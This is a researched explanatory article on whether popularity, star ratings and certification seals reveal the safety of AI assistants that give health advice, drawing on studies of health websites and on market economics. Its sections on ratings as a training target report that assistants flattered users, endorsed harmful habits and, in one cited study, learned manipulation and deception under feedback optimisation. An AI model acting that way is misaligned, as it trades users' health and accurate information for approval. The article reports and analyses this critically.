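# Do popularity and user ratings track the safety of AI assistants that give advice?

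## What popularity counts, ratings and seals are, and why people rely on them

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary conversation, and more people are asking them about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what was causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% used them for health at least once a month, up from about 17% two years earlier. These people have many assistants to choose from. Most can't check the answers, but they can see how many others use an assistant, how users rate it, and whether an organisation vouches for it.

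Suppose a woman's calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. She opens a store of AI assistants, searches for "doctor" and gets half a dozen results. One has 500,000 conversations and 4.3 stars. Another has 20,000 conversations, 4.8 stars and a badge from a certifying body she has never heard of. Outside the store, she could ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT, or ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version for medical questions. She has no medical training and only a few minutes to choose.

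OpenAI opened a store much like this in January 2024 for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that third parties configure for a particular purpose. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI described the store's aim as helping people find "useful and popular" GPTs, and it included a leaderboard to help them do so. Six weeks later, it let users rate GPTs and gave each one an About page showing its rating and conversation count. *GPT Release Notes* describes the ratings as a signal for other users. OpenAI is now replacing custom GPTs with plugins, and *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces. Google's app store for phones shows downloads and ratings in much the same way, so these measures will outlast custom GPTs.

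A popularity signal is a count of use or attention, such as conversations, downloads, visits or links from other web pages. Users produce it simply by using the product, and the platform adds it up. A user rating is a judgement that some users choose to give through stars, a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers, and it reflects their impression of the answer. A quality seal is a badge that the owner of a site, app or assistant can display after a third party has checked it, more or less carefully, against criteria the third party set. The best-known badge on health websites was the Health On the Net Foundation's HONcode seal, which ended in 2022.

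### Why people go by the signs

Checking an answer is hard. To judge the answer about her calf, the woman would have to know what it left out, which is what she came to learn.

In *How do consumers search for and appraise health information* (Eysenbach and Köhler, 2002), 21 internet users in Heidelberg said in focus groups that they judged a health site mainly by its source, a professional design, a scientific or official touch, the language and the ease of use. The researchers then watched 17 people, six of them from the focus groups, look up answers to health questions in a usability laboratory. Nobody opened an "about us" page or a disclaimer, and nobody clicked the Health on the Net logo that some of the sites carried. Participants stayed on each site for 69 seconds on average, and when asked afterwards where particular answers had come from, they could name the site or its owner for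 only about a fifth of them. Of their 289 clicks on search results, 281 (97%) went to one of the first ten links.

So these searchers hardly looked at any sign of quality themselves and mostly read what the search engine ranked highest. The study was small, and its participants had no personal stake in the answers, so people with a real symptom may well take more care. Participants may also have noticed logos without clicking on them. But comparing the study with a survey shows another gap between what people say and what they do. For *What Is Health Information Quality?*, researchers at the University of Brighton asked 329 people, mostly well educated, what made them trust a health website. Respondents ranked information on symptoms, treatments and side effects as most important and a page's position in the search results among the least important, although position determined nearly every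 click in Heidelberg.

*Setting the Public Agenda for Online Health Search* (Greenberg, D'Andrea and Lorence, 2004) describes a study by Consumer WebWatch, a project of the US consumer organisation Consumers Union, in which nearly half of consumers judged a site's credibility partly by its visual design. A parallel group of health and finance specialists cared much more about the breadth, depth and quality of the information.

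### Accuracy, safety and satisfaction

Accuracy is how well advice agrees with the best available evidence. Safety depends on how often and how severely following an assistant's answers would harm the user, including through what the answers omit. Satisfaction is how pleased the user is, and it is the only one of the three that a star rating records directly.

Suppose doctors list ten points that a good answer about a woman's swollen calf should contain, and an assistant gets nine of them right, including that most calf pain comes from muscles, how to rest the leg and which painkillers are suitable. It leaves out that a swollen calf after a long flight may mean a blood clot, that a clot can travel to the lungs, and that she should see a doctor the same day. The answer scores 90% for accuracy but is dangerous, and if it is kind and reassuring, she may well give it five stars because she goes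 to bed relieved. An assistant that sent everybody with a sore leg straight to hospital would catch her clot, but it would give most other people the wrong advice and probably annoy them.

Safety also depends on who is asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and picked out 15,555 conversations about health. An AI model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored each answer from 1 to 7 (safest) based on the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of safeguards, such as a warning or a referral to a doctor. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer. The most common score was 7, but between 21% and 26% of conversations, depending on the country, scored 3 or lower, which the researchers counted as high-risk.

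The researchers then had the AI judge score a subset of the conversations again, this time with whatever the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk, and fitness advice worsened most. Fasting, for example, poses little risk to a healthy adult but a serious risk to somebody with an ulcer, and a judge that sees only the answer can't tell which user it is for. These ratings are an AI model's estimates, based on a sample of crowdworkers, and nobody followed up on what happened to the users. However, one of the researchers read 128 of the flagged conversations and found a concrete failure in every one.

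By comparison, user satisfaction varies little. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of Americans who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and only 5% were dissatisfied. The two studies cover different people in different countries, so their figures can't be subtracted from each other. Still, when 95% of users are content, satisfaction ratings are of little use for telling good advice from bad.

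### How researchers check a signal

To test a signal such as a link count or star rating, researchers need a second measurement that doesn't depend on it. They might collect fifty websites on depression, record how many links or stars each has, score the content of each in some other way, and check whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The result is only meaningful if the content scores are accurate.

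The most direct measure of accuracy is an evidence-based score. Researchers turn a clinical guideline, which is an official summary of what the research supports, into a list of statements and count how many each source gets right. This measures accuracy about as well as any method can, but it is laborious and needs an up-to-date guideline. A plain count also gives every statement the same weight, so leaving out a warning about a blood clot lowers the score no more than leaving out a tip about stretching.

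Many studies use a questionnaire instead. The University of Oxford's *DISCERN*, from 1997, has 16 questions about written information on treatments, and a rater answers each on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight questions concern reliability, such as whether the aims are clear, whether the sources and dates are visible, and whether the text is balanced and mentions uncertainty. Seven concern the treatments themselves, including how each works, its benefits and risks, and what happens without treatment. The last is an overall rating. Researchers often add up the first 15 answers, and *Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 as an Online Outpatient Assistant in Puerperal Mastitis Management* lists the usual bands for the total as 39 to 50 for fair, 51 to 62 for good and 63 or more for excellent.

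DISCERN is convenient because a layperson can fill it in without specialist knowledge, but this also limits what it can assess. The University of Oxford states that the tool cannot assess the accuracy of the evidence behind a publication, because that would mean checking other sources. A balanced, well-referenced leaflet can therefore score highly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

The JAMA benchmarks are cruder still. They come from an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* by Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio (1997), *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*, and they amount to four yes-or-no points:

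- authorship: the page names its authors and their credentials
- attribution: it gives references for its claims
- disclosure: it states who owns it, who pays for it and any conflicts of interest
- currency: it shows when somebody wrote or updated it

The reasoning behind them was that web readers should use the same clues as print readers, an argument the American Medical Association's *Principles governing AMA Web sites* makes explicitly. Using those clues is a sensible habit, but they are a weak measure of whether the advice is right.

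Studies of AI assistants show how weakly the JAMA benchmarks, which check for an author, references, disclosures and a date, track the quality of advice. *Evaluation of the quality of information provided by ChatGPT* had three reviewers score ChatGPT's answers about surgery on a torn biceps tendon. The answers met none of the four benchmarks but scored 44.3 on DISCERN, which counts as fair. In *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, four AI-written leaflets on diabetes also scored 0 on the JAMA benchmarks, while 75 websites averaged 2.74. Their DISCERN scores, which an AI assigned, were 61.0 for the leaflets and 58.5 for the websites, too close to show a difference. The same mismatch appears within DISCERN. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* put questions about fasting with kidney disease to ChatGPT-5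 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both averaged above 4 out of 5 on DISCERN, and both scored lowest on whether it was clear when the information was produced. These low scores all follow from the format, since a chat reply has no byline. Neither a chatbot's 0 nor a website's 4 on the JAMA benchmarks is evidence of whether the advice is good.

Researchers usually summarise the relationship between two sets of numbers with a correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect linear relationship in which both rise together). Suppose that r = 0.6 between the popularity of websites and their accuracy, and that both follow a bell curve. If you pick two sites at random, the more popular one will be more accurate about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Popularity is then a useful guide to accuracy, but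 a site more popular than about 84% of the others still has nearly a one in four chance of being less accurate than average. The coefficient also doesn't measure how bad the errors are.

For websites, the popularity measure was often PageRank, the score Google began with. A page earns PageRank from the pages that link to it, and a link counts for more if the linking page has a high score and few other links. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page give the formula PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)], where T1 to Tn are the pages linking to page A, C is the number of links leaving each of them, and d is a constant they usually set to 0.85. They describe a page's PageRank as the chance of finding a surfer on that page if the surfer clicks on links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to some other page.

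That calculation does not measure whether a page's content is true. Brin and Page argued that it matched people's subjective idea of importance, which is different from truth but perhaps related to it.

### Health websites as a precedent

Researchers first tested popularity counts, ratings and seals on health websites because bad health advice could clearly do harm and the audience was huge. Greenberg and colleagues cite surveys in which 80% of Americans with internet access had looked for health information online by 2003, and 69% of consumers did not discuss what they found with a doctor or nurse. Medicine also had guidelines to score the pages against, which few other fields of advice have. And anyone could count the links to a site, whereas companies usually keep their usage figures private.

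A web page is the same for every reader, so one careful score applies to all of them until someone edits the page. A score for an AI assistant doesn't cover every user in this way, because the assistant writes a new answer each time, and that answer depends on how the user phrased the question, what else they mentioned and which model is running. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it automatically switches the custom GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one, so a star average built up over two years may combine ratings of several different systems, some of which no longer exist.

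The new model isn't necessarily safer, either. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The newest model in their data, GPT-5.2, did better in India and Nigeria. They couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it. Even so, a rating from 2024 is poor evidence about an assistant in 2026.

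Assistants also differ from websites in that they can be trained on their own ratings, which can then shape the advice later users get. A web page doesn't change until its owner rewrites it. The company behind an assistant can feed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into training, and the next version will then produce more of whatever earned approval. If users reward correct answers, this makes the assistant more accurate. If they reward comfort, it encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of good advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella blamed sycophancy for most of the cases in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's harmful habits or encouraged people in a mental crisis to rely on it instead of seeking professional help.

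## When a popularity count, a rating or a seal can reveal safety

A signal can reveal safety only if something makes safer assistants score higher on it. For star ratings, users would have to notice unsafe advice and mark it down. For popularity counts, users would have to leave unsafe assistants for safer ones. For seals, the certifier would have to turn unsafe applicants away. Economists and statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when these conditions are likely to hold, mostly by studying markets other than AI, such as repairs, pop songs and privacy badges.

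### Advice as a credence good

Economists sort products by when the buyer can judge them. You can judge a search good, such as a coat, by inspecting it before you buy it, but you have to use an experience good, such as wine, to know whether you like it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether the mechanic had to replace the part.

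Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, list undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging as the ways a seller can exploit this. Overcharging matters less when advice is free, but undertreatment and overtreatment can still occur. An assistant undertreats if it tells a woman with a blood clot to rest her leg, and overtreats if it sends everybody with a sore calf to hospital.

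You can check some advice quickly. If you ask an assistant how to silence your phone, you know within a minute whether the answer was right. Health advice is often harder to check, partly because people rate an answer when they read it, and a clot may take days to cause harm. It is also hard to trace an outcome back to the advice. Suppose a woman has a sore calf after a flight and an assistant tells her to rest it. Most sore calves get better by themselves, so if she has only strained a muscle, the advice will seem to have worked, even if the assistant never warns anybody about clots. If she has a clot and ends up in hospital, she may blame the flight. Even if she blames the assistant, the rating she gave when she felt reassured will stay the same unless she goes back and changes it.

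In the meantime, people judge advice by what they can see. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who took legal advice from AI, found that most reported no checks before acting on it. The advice seemed credible because of its form. Some users may have checked but not mentioned it in their posts.

Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants to see what keeps sellers of credence goods honest. The sellers knew which treatment each buyer needed, but the buyers didn't. Some versions made sellers liable, meaning that they had to solve the buyer's problem. In others, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, or choose between several sellers. Liability made a large difference and reputation very little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little treatment.

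Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran similar markets with language models as the sellers and people as the buyers. Without liability, buyers mostly kept away from the models. The exception was models that had data from earlier games between humans and could charge only for the treatment they provided. These models set sensible prices and attracted more buyers but then undertreated them on a large scale, so in that market the number of customers was a poor guide to how well a seller treated them.

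### What makes a seal informative

A seal comes from a third party, so in principle it can get around the user's ignorance. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, worked out the minimum it has to achieve. Let t mean that an assistant is trustworthy and s that it has the seal. P(t) is the probability that an assistant picked at random is trustworthy, and P(t | s) is the probability once you have seen the seal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

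P(t | s) = P(s | t) × P(t) / [P(s | t) × P(t) + P(s | not t) × P(not t)]

The seal is good news only if P(t | s) is greater than P(t). Dividing both sides by P(t) and multiplying by the denominator turns this into:

P(s | t) > P(s | t) × P(t) + P(s | not t) × P(not t)

Since P(t) and P(not t) add up to 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the two rates at which trustworthy and untrustworthy assistants get the seal. A number can exceed an average of itself and another number only if the other number is smaller. So the condition is simply:

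P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

Trustworthy assistants must get the seal at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. It doesn't matter how strict the criteria sound.

Suppose a store has 1,000 assistants, of which 800 are trustworthy. A careful certifier gives its seal to 30% of the trustworthy ones (240) and 10% of the others (20). An assistant with the seal then has a 92% chance of being trustworthy, up from 80%. If a lax certifier instead gives its seal to the same 240 trustworthy assistants and 60% of the others (120), the chance drops to 67%. A user would then do better to pick an assistant without the seal, since 560 of those 640 (88%) are trustworthy.

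There is a reason to expect the lax case. A badge does little for a well-known assistant with a good record but a lot for a dubious one that nobody has heard of. If getting the badge takes only a fee and a self-assessment form, the dubious ones will apply more eagerly, which economists call adverse selection. Certifiers also have a motive to let this happen because, as Edelman points out, they earn a fee only for the sites they approve. Edelman found that websites with the privacy seal TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites that result as a warning about certificates for AI agents, since the certifiers could be incompetent or could end up serving the companies they certify.

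Edelman gives two reasons why companies may keep paying for a worthless seal. Some users are naive and never learn to ignore it, and if there are enough of them, the seal pays for itself. Others learn slowly and judge the seal by the sites that carried it in earlier years, so the good reputation of the first members helps to sell it to worse sites later. If users do learn this slowly, the average quality of certified sites should fall over time, and a long-established seal is worth re-evaluating.

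People seem to learn slowly about AI. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand each of a series of decisions to an AI system from a pool of ten, some of which were bad. Participants with no information about quality used the systems too little when few were bad and too much when many were, and they adjusted only slightly over the rounds. Those who could see each system's accuracy score, but not a second measure of its quality, usually avoided the bad systems. Their decisions improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool.

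An honest but incomplete label can still help a lot if people look at it. Even *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, acknowledges that many buyers choose by price, convenience, speed or brand.

### How an average hides rare harm

When few users are harmed, the average rating would barely move even if all of them left honest ratings. Suppose that 999 users give an assistant an average of 4.6 stars and one user who was badly harmed by its advice gives it 1 star. The new average is (999 × 4.6 + 1) / 1,000 = 4.596, which a store that shows one decimal place will still display as 4.6. The displayed rating would fall to 4.5 only if at least 14 of the 1,000 users were badly harmed and gave 1 star.

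An equally pleasant assistant that badly harms ten users in 1,000 would average 4.564, only 0.03 stars below that assistant. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, the average of 1,000 ratings is uncertain by about 0.03 stars. The assistant that is ten times as dangerous would therefore have the higher rating nearly a quarter of the time by chance. If it were also slightly more pleasant, it would usually be rated higher.

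The calculation overstates how well ratings reveal harm, because people in hospital may not rate the app and people who died can't. Other users would learn much more from the single one-star review, which describes what happened, than from the average rating.

### Comparing only the top results

People rarely choose from the whole field. The searchers in Heidelberg rarely went beyond the first ten links, and a store's leaderboard offers a similarly narrow choice. This weakens any correlation between popularity and accuracy, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. If r is the correlation over the whole field, the correlation within the band that users see is:

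r′ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the spread (standard deviation) of popularity within the band divided by its spread over the whole field. Suppose r = 0.59 and the assistants a user sees have 40% of the full spread in popularity, so u = 0.4. The top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.59 = 0.236 and the bottom is √(1 + 0.348 × (0.16 − 1)) = 0.841, so r′ = 0.28. Within the band, the more popular of two assistants is more accurate only about 59% of the time, compared with about 70% over the whole field.

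This happens because the differences in popularity have shrunk while everything else that affects accuracy varies as much as before. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows the effect in real data. Among several hundred people who took both of the main US college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, the correlation between the two scores was 0.66. Among those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, it was 0.43. The spread of SAT scores in that group was 51% of the full spread, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 for a reduction of that size.

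Statisticians usually use the formula in reverse, to estimate the full correlation from a restricted sample. The CBU statistics Wiki traces this correction to Thorndike in 1949 and notes that it assumes a straight-line relationship that is equally accurate in the narrow and wide ranges. Those assumptions may not hold for AI assistants, but a narrower range would still tend to weaken the correlation.

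Range restriction is a problem for researchers as well as users. Researchers who compare only the ten most popular sites may find almost no correlation between popularity and safety and conclude that popularity is useless, although much less safe sites may have been too unpopular to make the top ten. But leaderboard positions are unlikely to help someone much in choosing between two assistants on the same list.

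### Popularity that feeds on itself

People see a popularity count before they choose, so their choices aren't independent and the count is less informative. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this effect in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, using a website where 14,341 participants could download songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw no download counts, while others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits, although the best songs rarely did badly.

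In *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking and showed people the false version. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave a fake up-vote to some of more than 100,000 comments on a website. Even a single fake up-vote made later up-votes more likely, while fake down-votes had no lasting effect because other users tended to cancel them out. If ratings of assistants work the same way, most errors will make assistants look better than they are.

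*How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to examine when ranking by popularity helps people choose better items. The model has 1,000 items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At each step, a user picks an item either by its popularity rank or with a probability proportional to its quality. When users chose entirely by quality, their picks had an average quality of about 0.67. Choosing entirely by popularity lowered the average to 0.5, the same as random picks, because items that happened to get an early lead kept it. Basing about 30% of choices on popularity gave the best results, but only if users looked a moderate way down the list. If they considered every item, or only the top few, popularity generally lowered the average quality.

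"Quality" in this model means how likely people are to pick an item when they can't see its popularity. So even in the best case, the ranking recovers what people would have liked anyway. That is arguably enough for songs, but not for medical advice.

People can also judge a song by listening to it. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data from the music experiment and found that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Listening gave them a second test that was less influenced by the download counts. Trying a health assistant doesn't give users a similar test of its safety, because a dangerous answer can read as well as a safe one.

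Popularity can also shape what developers make. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who saw popularity figures preferred to build on already popular images, made less radical changes, and took longer to arrive at better-looking images. Developers who copy the top assistant in a store might similarly take longer to find better designs. Popularity figures can also be manipulated. Ciampaglia and colleagues mention fake reviews and social bots as ways to do this, and some conversation counts in OpenAI's GPT Store look suspicious.

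### Ratings as a training target

A measure often stops working once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Sounder assistants may well get somewhat higher ratings while nobody optimises for them. But once a company trains its model to raise its ratings, sycophancy can push them up without making the advice safer. Rare harms won't prevent this, because they barely affect the average rating.

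*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that language models trained on user feedback began to behave in manipulative and harmful ways. The researchers had combined established training techniques, and they expected that any interested company could do the same as well or better. They also noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions came from some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. Those cases are few, and such platforms may attract more vulnerable users in the first place. But a milder version of the problem has appeared in a mainstream product. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after it made the model too flattering.

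### Why the signals might work anyway

Crowds are good at noticing obvious failures. An assistant that crashes, invents phone numbers or recommends something that makes people sick within the hour will lose users and stars. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* also describes how a better option can recover from a bad start. Some people resist the influence of the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option may eventually take the lead. This requires enough people who can tell which option is better. For medical advice, these might be doctors and nurses, who are a small share of the users.

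Ratings can work even for credence goods. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, loosened the memory modules in laptops so that the laptops wouldn't start, and sent them to 58 repair shops in Berlin. The proper repair was to push the modules back in, and every shop fixed the computer. Shops with above-median online ratings charged €43.48 on average, and those below the median charged €59.52. Customers couldn't tell whether a shop had overcharged them, and their ratings depended largely on whether the staff were friendly and the repair had worked. So the shops that did better on the things customers could judge also tended to overcharge less.

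The difference was barely statistically significant, and it depended on the reviews being genuine. Among the reviews that the review site Yelp's software sets aside as less reliable, more positive ratings went with higher prices.

Whether the result carries over to AI advice depends on whether the qualities users like go together with safety. A friendly repair shop may well be honest too, but the link is less clear for an assistant. A warning about a blood clot is unwelcome, so the friendliest answer may leave it out.

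The other argument for treating popularity as a sign of safety is that large providers have more to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that the threat of losing future business can keep sellers to their promises without help from the courts. A company with a hundred million users has a lot of future business at stake. It can also spread the cost of safety work over all of them, and it will see rare failures more often. A harm that strikes one user in 10,000 will happen about 100 times among a million users and probably not at all among a thousand.

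*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a version of this argument mathematically. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it and lose reputation or face fines when it misbehaves. In this analysis, total investment in safety generally rises as the market grows, and never falls. The company that provides the language model may still invest too little, because the firms don't fully pay it for the benefit they get. That would matter for custom GPTs, where a third party sets up the assistant and OpenAI supplies the model. Tsoy's result is about the size of a whole market, so it doesn't directly show that the most popular assistant in a store is the safest. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks.

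In Tsoy's formulas, market size affects safety investment through its product with the penalty for unsafe behaviour, so doubling the market while halving the penalty leaves investment unchanged. When users can't trace harm back to the advice, the provider avoids much of the penalty, however many users it has, unless a court or regulator imposes it. This fits the laboratory experiments by Dulleck and colleagues, in which liability kept sellers honest and reputation had little effect.

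## Surveys of health websites: were the popular ones more accurate?

If large providers take more care because they have more to lose, the most popular health websites should have been the most accurate. Researchers have tested this since the late 1990s, mostly with cross-sectional surveys, which compare many sites at one point in time. Some surveys found a moderate correlation and others found none. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the sites and what they counted as quality.

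### Popular sites offered different content

Meric, Bernstam and colleagues (2002), in *Breast cancer on the world wide web*, searched Google for "breast cancer" and split the top 200 sites into a more popular and a less popular group. They did this three times, by Google's ranking, by the number of links Google reported, and by the number reported by AltaVista, another search engine. By Google's ranking, the more popular sites were more likely to describe ongoing clinical trials (27% against 12%), the results of trials (12% against 3%) and ways of adjusting to the illness emotionally and socially (48% against 23%). But the two groups were about equally likely to name authors, give references, show dates and disclose owners. The researchers concluded that popularity was associated with the type of content but not its quality.

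Those four points are the JAMA benchmarks, so the survey tested whether popular sites were more open about themselves. Its results would also be evidence about accuracy if open sites were more accurate. An abstract from the same group, *Quality and accuracy of breast cancer information on the World Wide Web* (2001), found some evidence that they were. Among 184 sites, 10% of those that met fewer than three benchmarks contained inaccurate medical information, compared with 2% of the rest. A larger study, *Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective*, found no such relationship. Two clinicians checked 343 breast cancer pages and found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of them (5.2%). None of the study's 15 quality criteria identified those pages. With only 18 inaccurate pages, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but a user could hardly have relied on the criteria.

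Links may also be a poor guide to accuracy. In a reply to *Breast cancer on the world wide web*, Masters pointed out that old pages keep their links. His example was a search for "most commonly used search engines", where the second result was a page from 1996 that didn't mention Google. Outdated medical advice could stay near the top in the same way. He also warned that website owners copy one another's mistakes without noticing, so someone who checks a strange claim on several sites may find the same error and take it as confirmation.

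### Sites scored against a guideline

Griffiths and Christensen (2005), in *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, measured accuracy much more directly. From 127 depression sites in the Open Directory, a list of websites compiled by people, they drew three at random for each PageRank level that occurred there, from 0 (obscure) to 7 (very well known), giving 24 sites. They scored each site against 20 statements from an Oxford University guideline on treating depression, and the two researchers' scores agreed closely (r = 0.94). One statement is that cognitive behaviour therapy works at least as well as drugs for mild to moderate depression. Another is that patients shouldn't stop taking antidepressants suddenly.

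PageRank correlated with the guideline score at r = 0.59. Three lay people with a history of depression also rated the sites with DISCERN, and their average rating correlated with the guideline score at 0.62. When two health professionals used DISCERN, the correlation was 0.80. So DISCERN ratings tracked accuracy here, even though DISCERN doesn't assess factual accuracy directly. PageRank did about as well as the lay raters and took almost no effort to use.

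The sites that lay raters found trustworthy also tended to score higher against the guidelines. The 15 sites that one rater trusted averaged 5.4 guideline points out of 20, and the other nine averaged 0.6. For another rater, the averages were 6.7 and 2.3. For the third, they were 4.8 and 2.2, but that difference could easily be chance. Attractiveness was almost unrelated to a site's score. One rater found all but one of the sites attractive, and for the other two, attractive sites scored about the same as the rest. The sites that raters would recommend to somebody else scored a little higher for all three, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

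This is evidence that users can sometimes sense accuracy, but it comes from three people who were filling in DISCERN at the same time, which makes a reader look at sources, balance and risks. An ordinary visitor who spends a minute on a site and then clicks a star isn't prompted to check those things. Griffiths and Christensen also warned that they had made many comparisons and that some would look significant by chance.

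Sites with more incoming links also tended to be more accurate about carpal tunnel syndrome, which is caused by pressure on a nerve in the wrist. Frické, Fallis and colleagues (2005), in *Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome*, had orthopaedic surgeons score 116 sites for accuracy and completeness, then tested 29 features that might indicate accuracy. A high Google toolbar rating, many incoming links and an unbiased presentation were among the few that did. Medical credentials for the author or sponsor did not indicate accuracy, although published guidelines recommend looking for them.

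### The depression study repeated, with an automated check

Griffiths, Tang and colleagues (2005), in *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites*, repeated the test on 30 new depression sites. They took six from each of five PageRank bands (0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8) to avoid range restriction. This time the correlation between PageRank and the guideline score was only 0.23, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 sites. When they left out the six sites with a PageRank of zero, it rose to 0.61.

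Some search specialists had argued that a PageRank of zero was a special value, not simply the bottom of the scale. That view fits the reported averages, spreads and correlations, which imply that the six sites with a PageRank of zero scored higher on average than the other 24. A user who avoided those six would have missed some of the best sites. Zero may have meant that Google had little information about a site, much as a new assistant in a store has few conversations whether it is good or bad.

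The two depression studies disagree less than they appear to, because both are compatible with a true correlation of 0.4. The study of 24 sites found a correlation of 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.80. The study of 30 sites found a correlation of 0.23, with an interval from about −0.14 to 0.55.

Griffiths and colleagues also built a computer program that scored the content of each site automatically. It had four steps:

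1. It downloaded a site and mixed its pages with a large number of ordinary web pages, so that words about depression stood out as they would on the web as a whole.
2. It scored every page with two long search queries. The relevance query held 20 words and 20 phrases that were common on 347 pages about depression and rare on 9,000 other pages. The quality query held 29 words and 20 phrases that set 110 high-quality depression pages apart from 3,002 others. The researchers made the quality query just long enough to include the name of every treatment that an earlier review had found to be effective.
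3. For each query, it gave the site a score of α × (average page score) + (1 − α) × (number of matching pages), with α = 0.75, and rescaled the results so that the best site scored 1.
4. It combined the two as γ × [β × quality + (1 − β) × relevance], with β = 0.70. The constant γ only stretched the scale to match the human scores.

The researchers chose β by testing different values on 29 training sites that people had already scored. They then ran the program on the new sites, except for one that blocked the download. Across the remaining 29, the program's scores correlated with the human guideline scores at 0.85. Adding PageRank to the program's scores didn't improve the prediction, so links seem to have provided no useful information about accuracy beyond what was in the text.

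The program couldn't interpret the text, and a page that dismissed cognitive behaviour therapy would contain many of the same words as one that recommended it. The program probably worked because sites that discussed the effective treatments at all mostly described them correctly. The researchers acknowledged that owners could add the right words to raise their scores, and that a site covering a single treatment might score too low. The program also judged only information about treatment. Even so, this crude check of content did better than a sophisticated measure of popularity.

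### Why other surveys found less

The depression studies deliberately included obscure sites, but many surveys start from search results and so contain only sites that are already fairly prominent. Even the "less popular" breast cancer sites were in Google's top 200. Samadbeik, Ahmadi and colleagues (2014), in *Health Information on Internet*, took Persian health sites from the first two pages of results on four search engines. None of the 71 sites in their final sample had a PageRank above 5, and 38% had a PageRank of 3. The correlation between PageRank and quality was close to zero (−0.09).

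The scoring also differed. Samadbeik and colleagues used a 21-point index with only six points for content, five for usability and four for availability, which covers things like whether the homepage loads within eight seconds and the links work. The sites averaged 3.5 out of 4 for availability and 1.7 out of 6 for content. PageRank had a correlation of 0.21 with the content score and −0.22 with the usability score. Neither was statistically significant, and they largely cancelled out in the total score.

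The survey also used traffic ranks from Alexa, a company that estimated how many visits websites received. The busier sites within Iran had slightly higher total scores (r = −0.29, negative because the busiest site is ranked first), so Samadbeik and colleagues suggested that users could treat the traffic rank as a first filter. However, while busier sites tended to be more open about advertising and sponsorship (−0.44) and to do better on features such as contact with a health professional (−0.31), the correlation between traffic rank and content was only −0.13.

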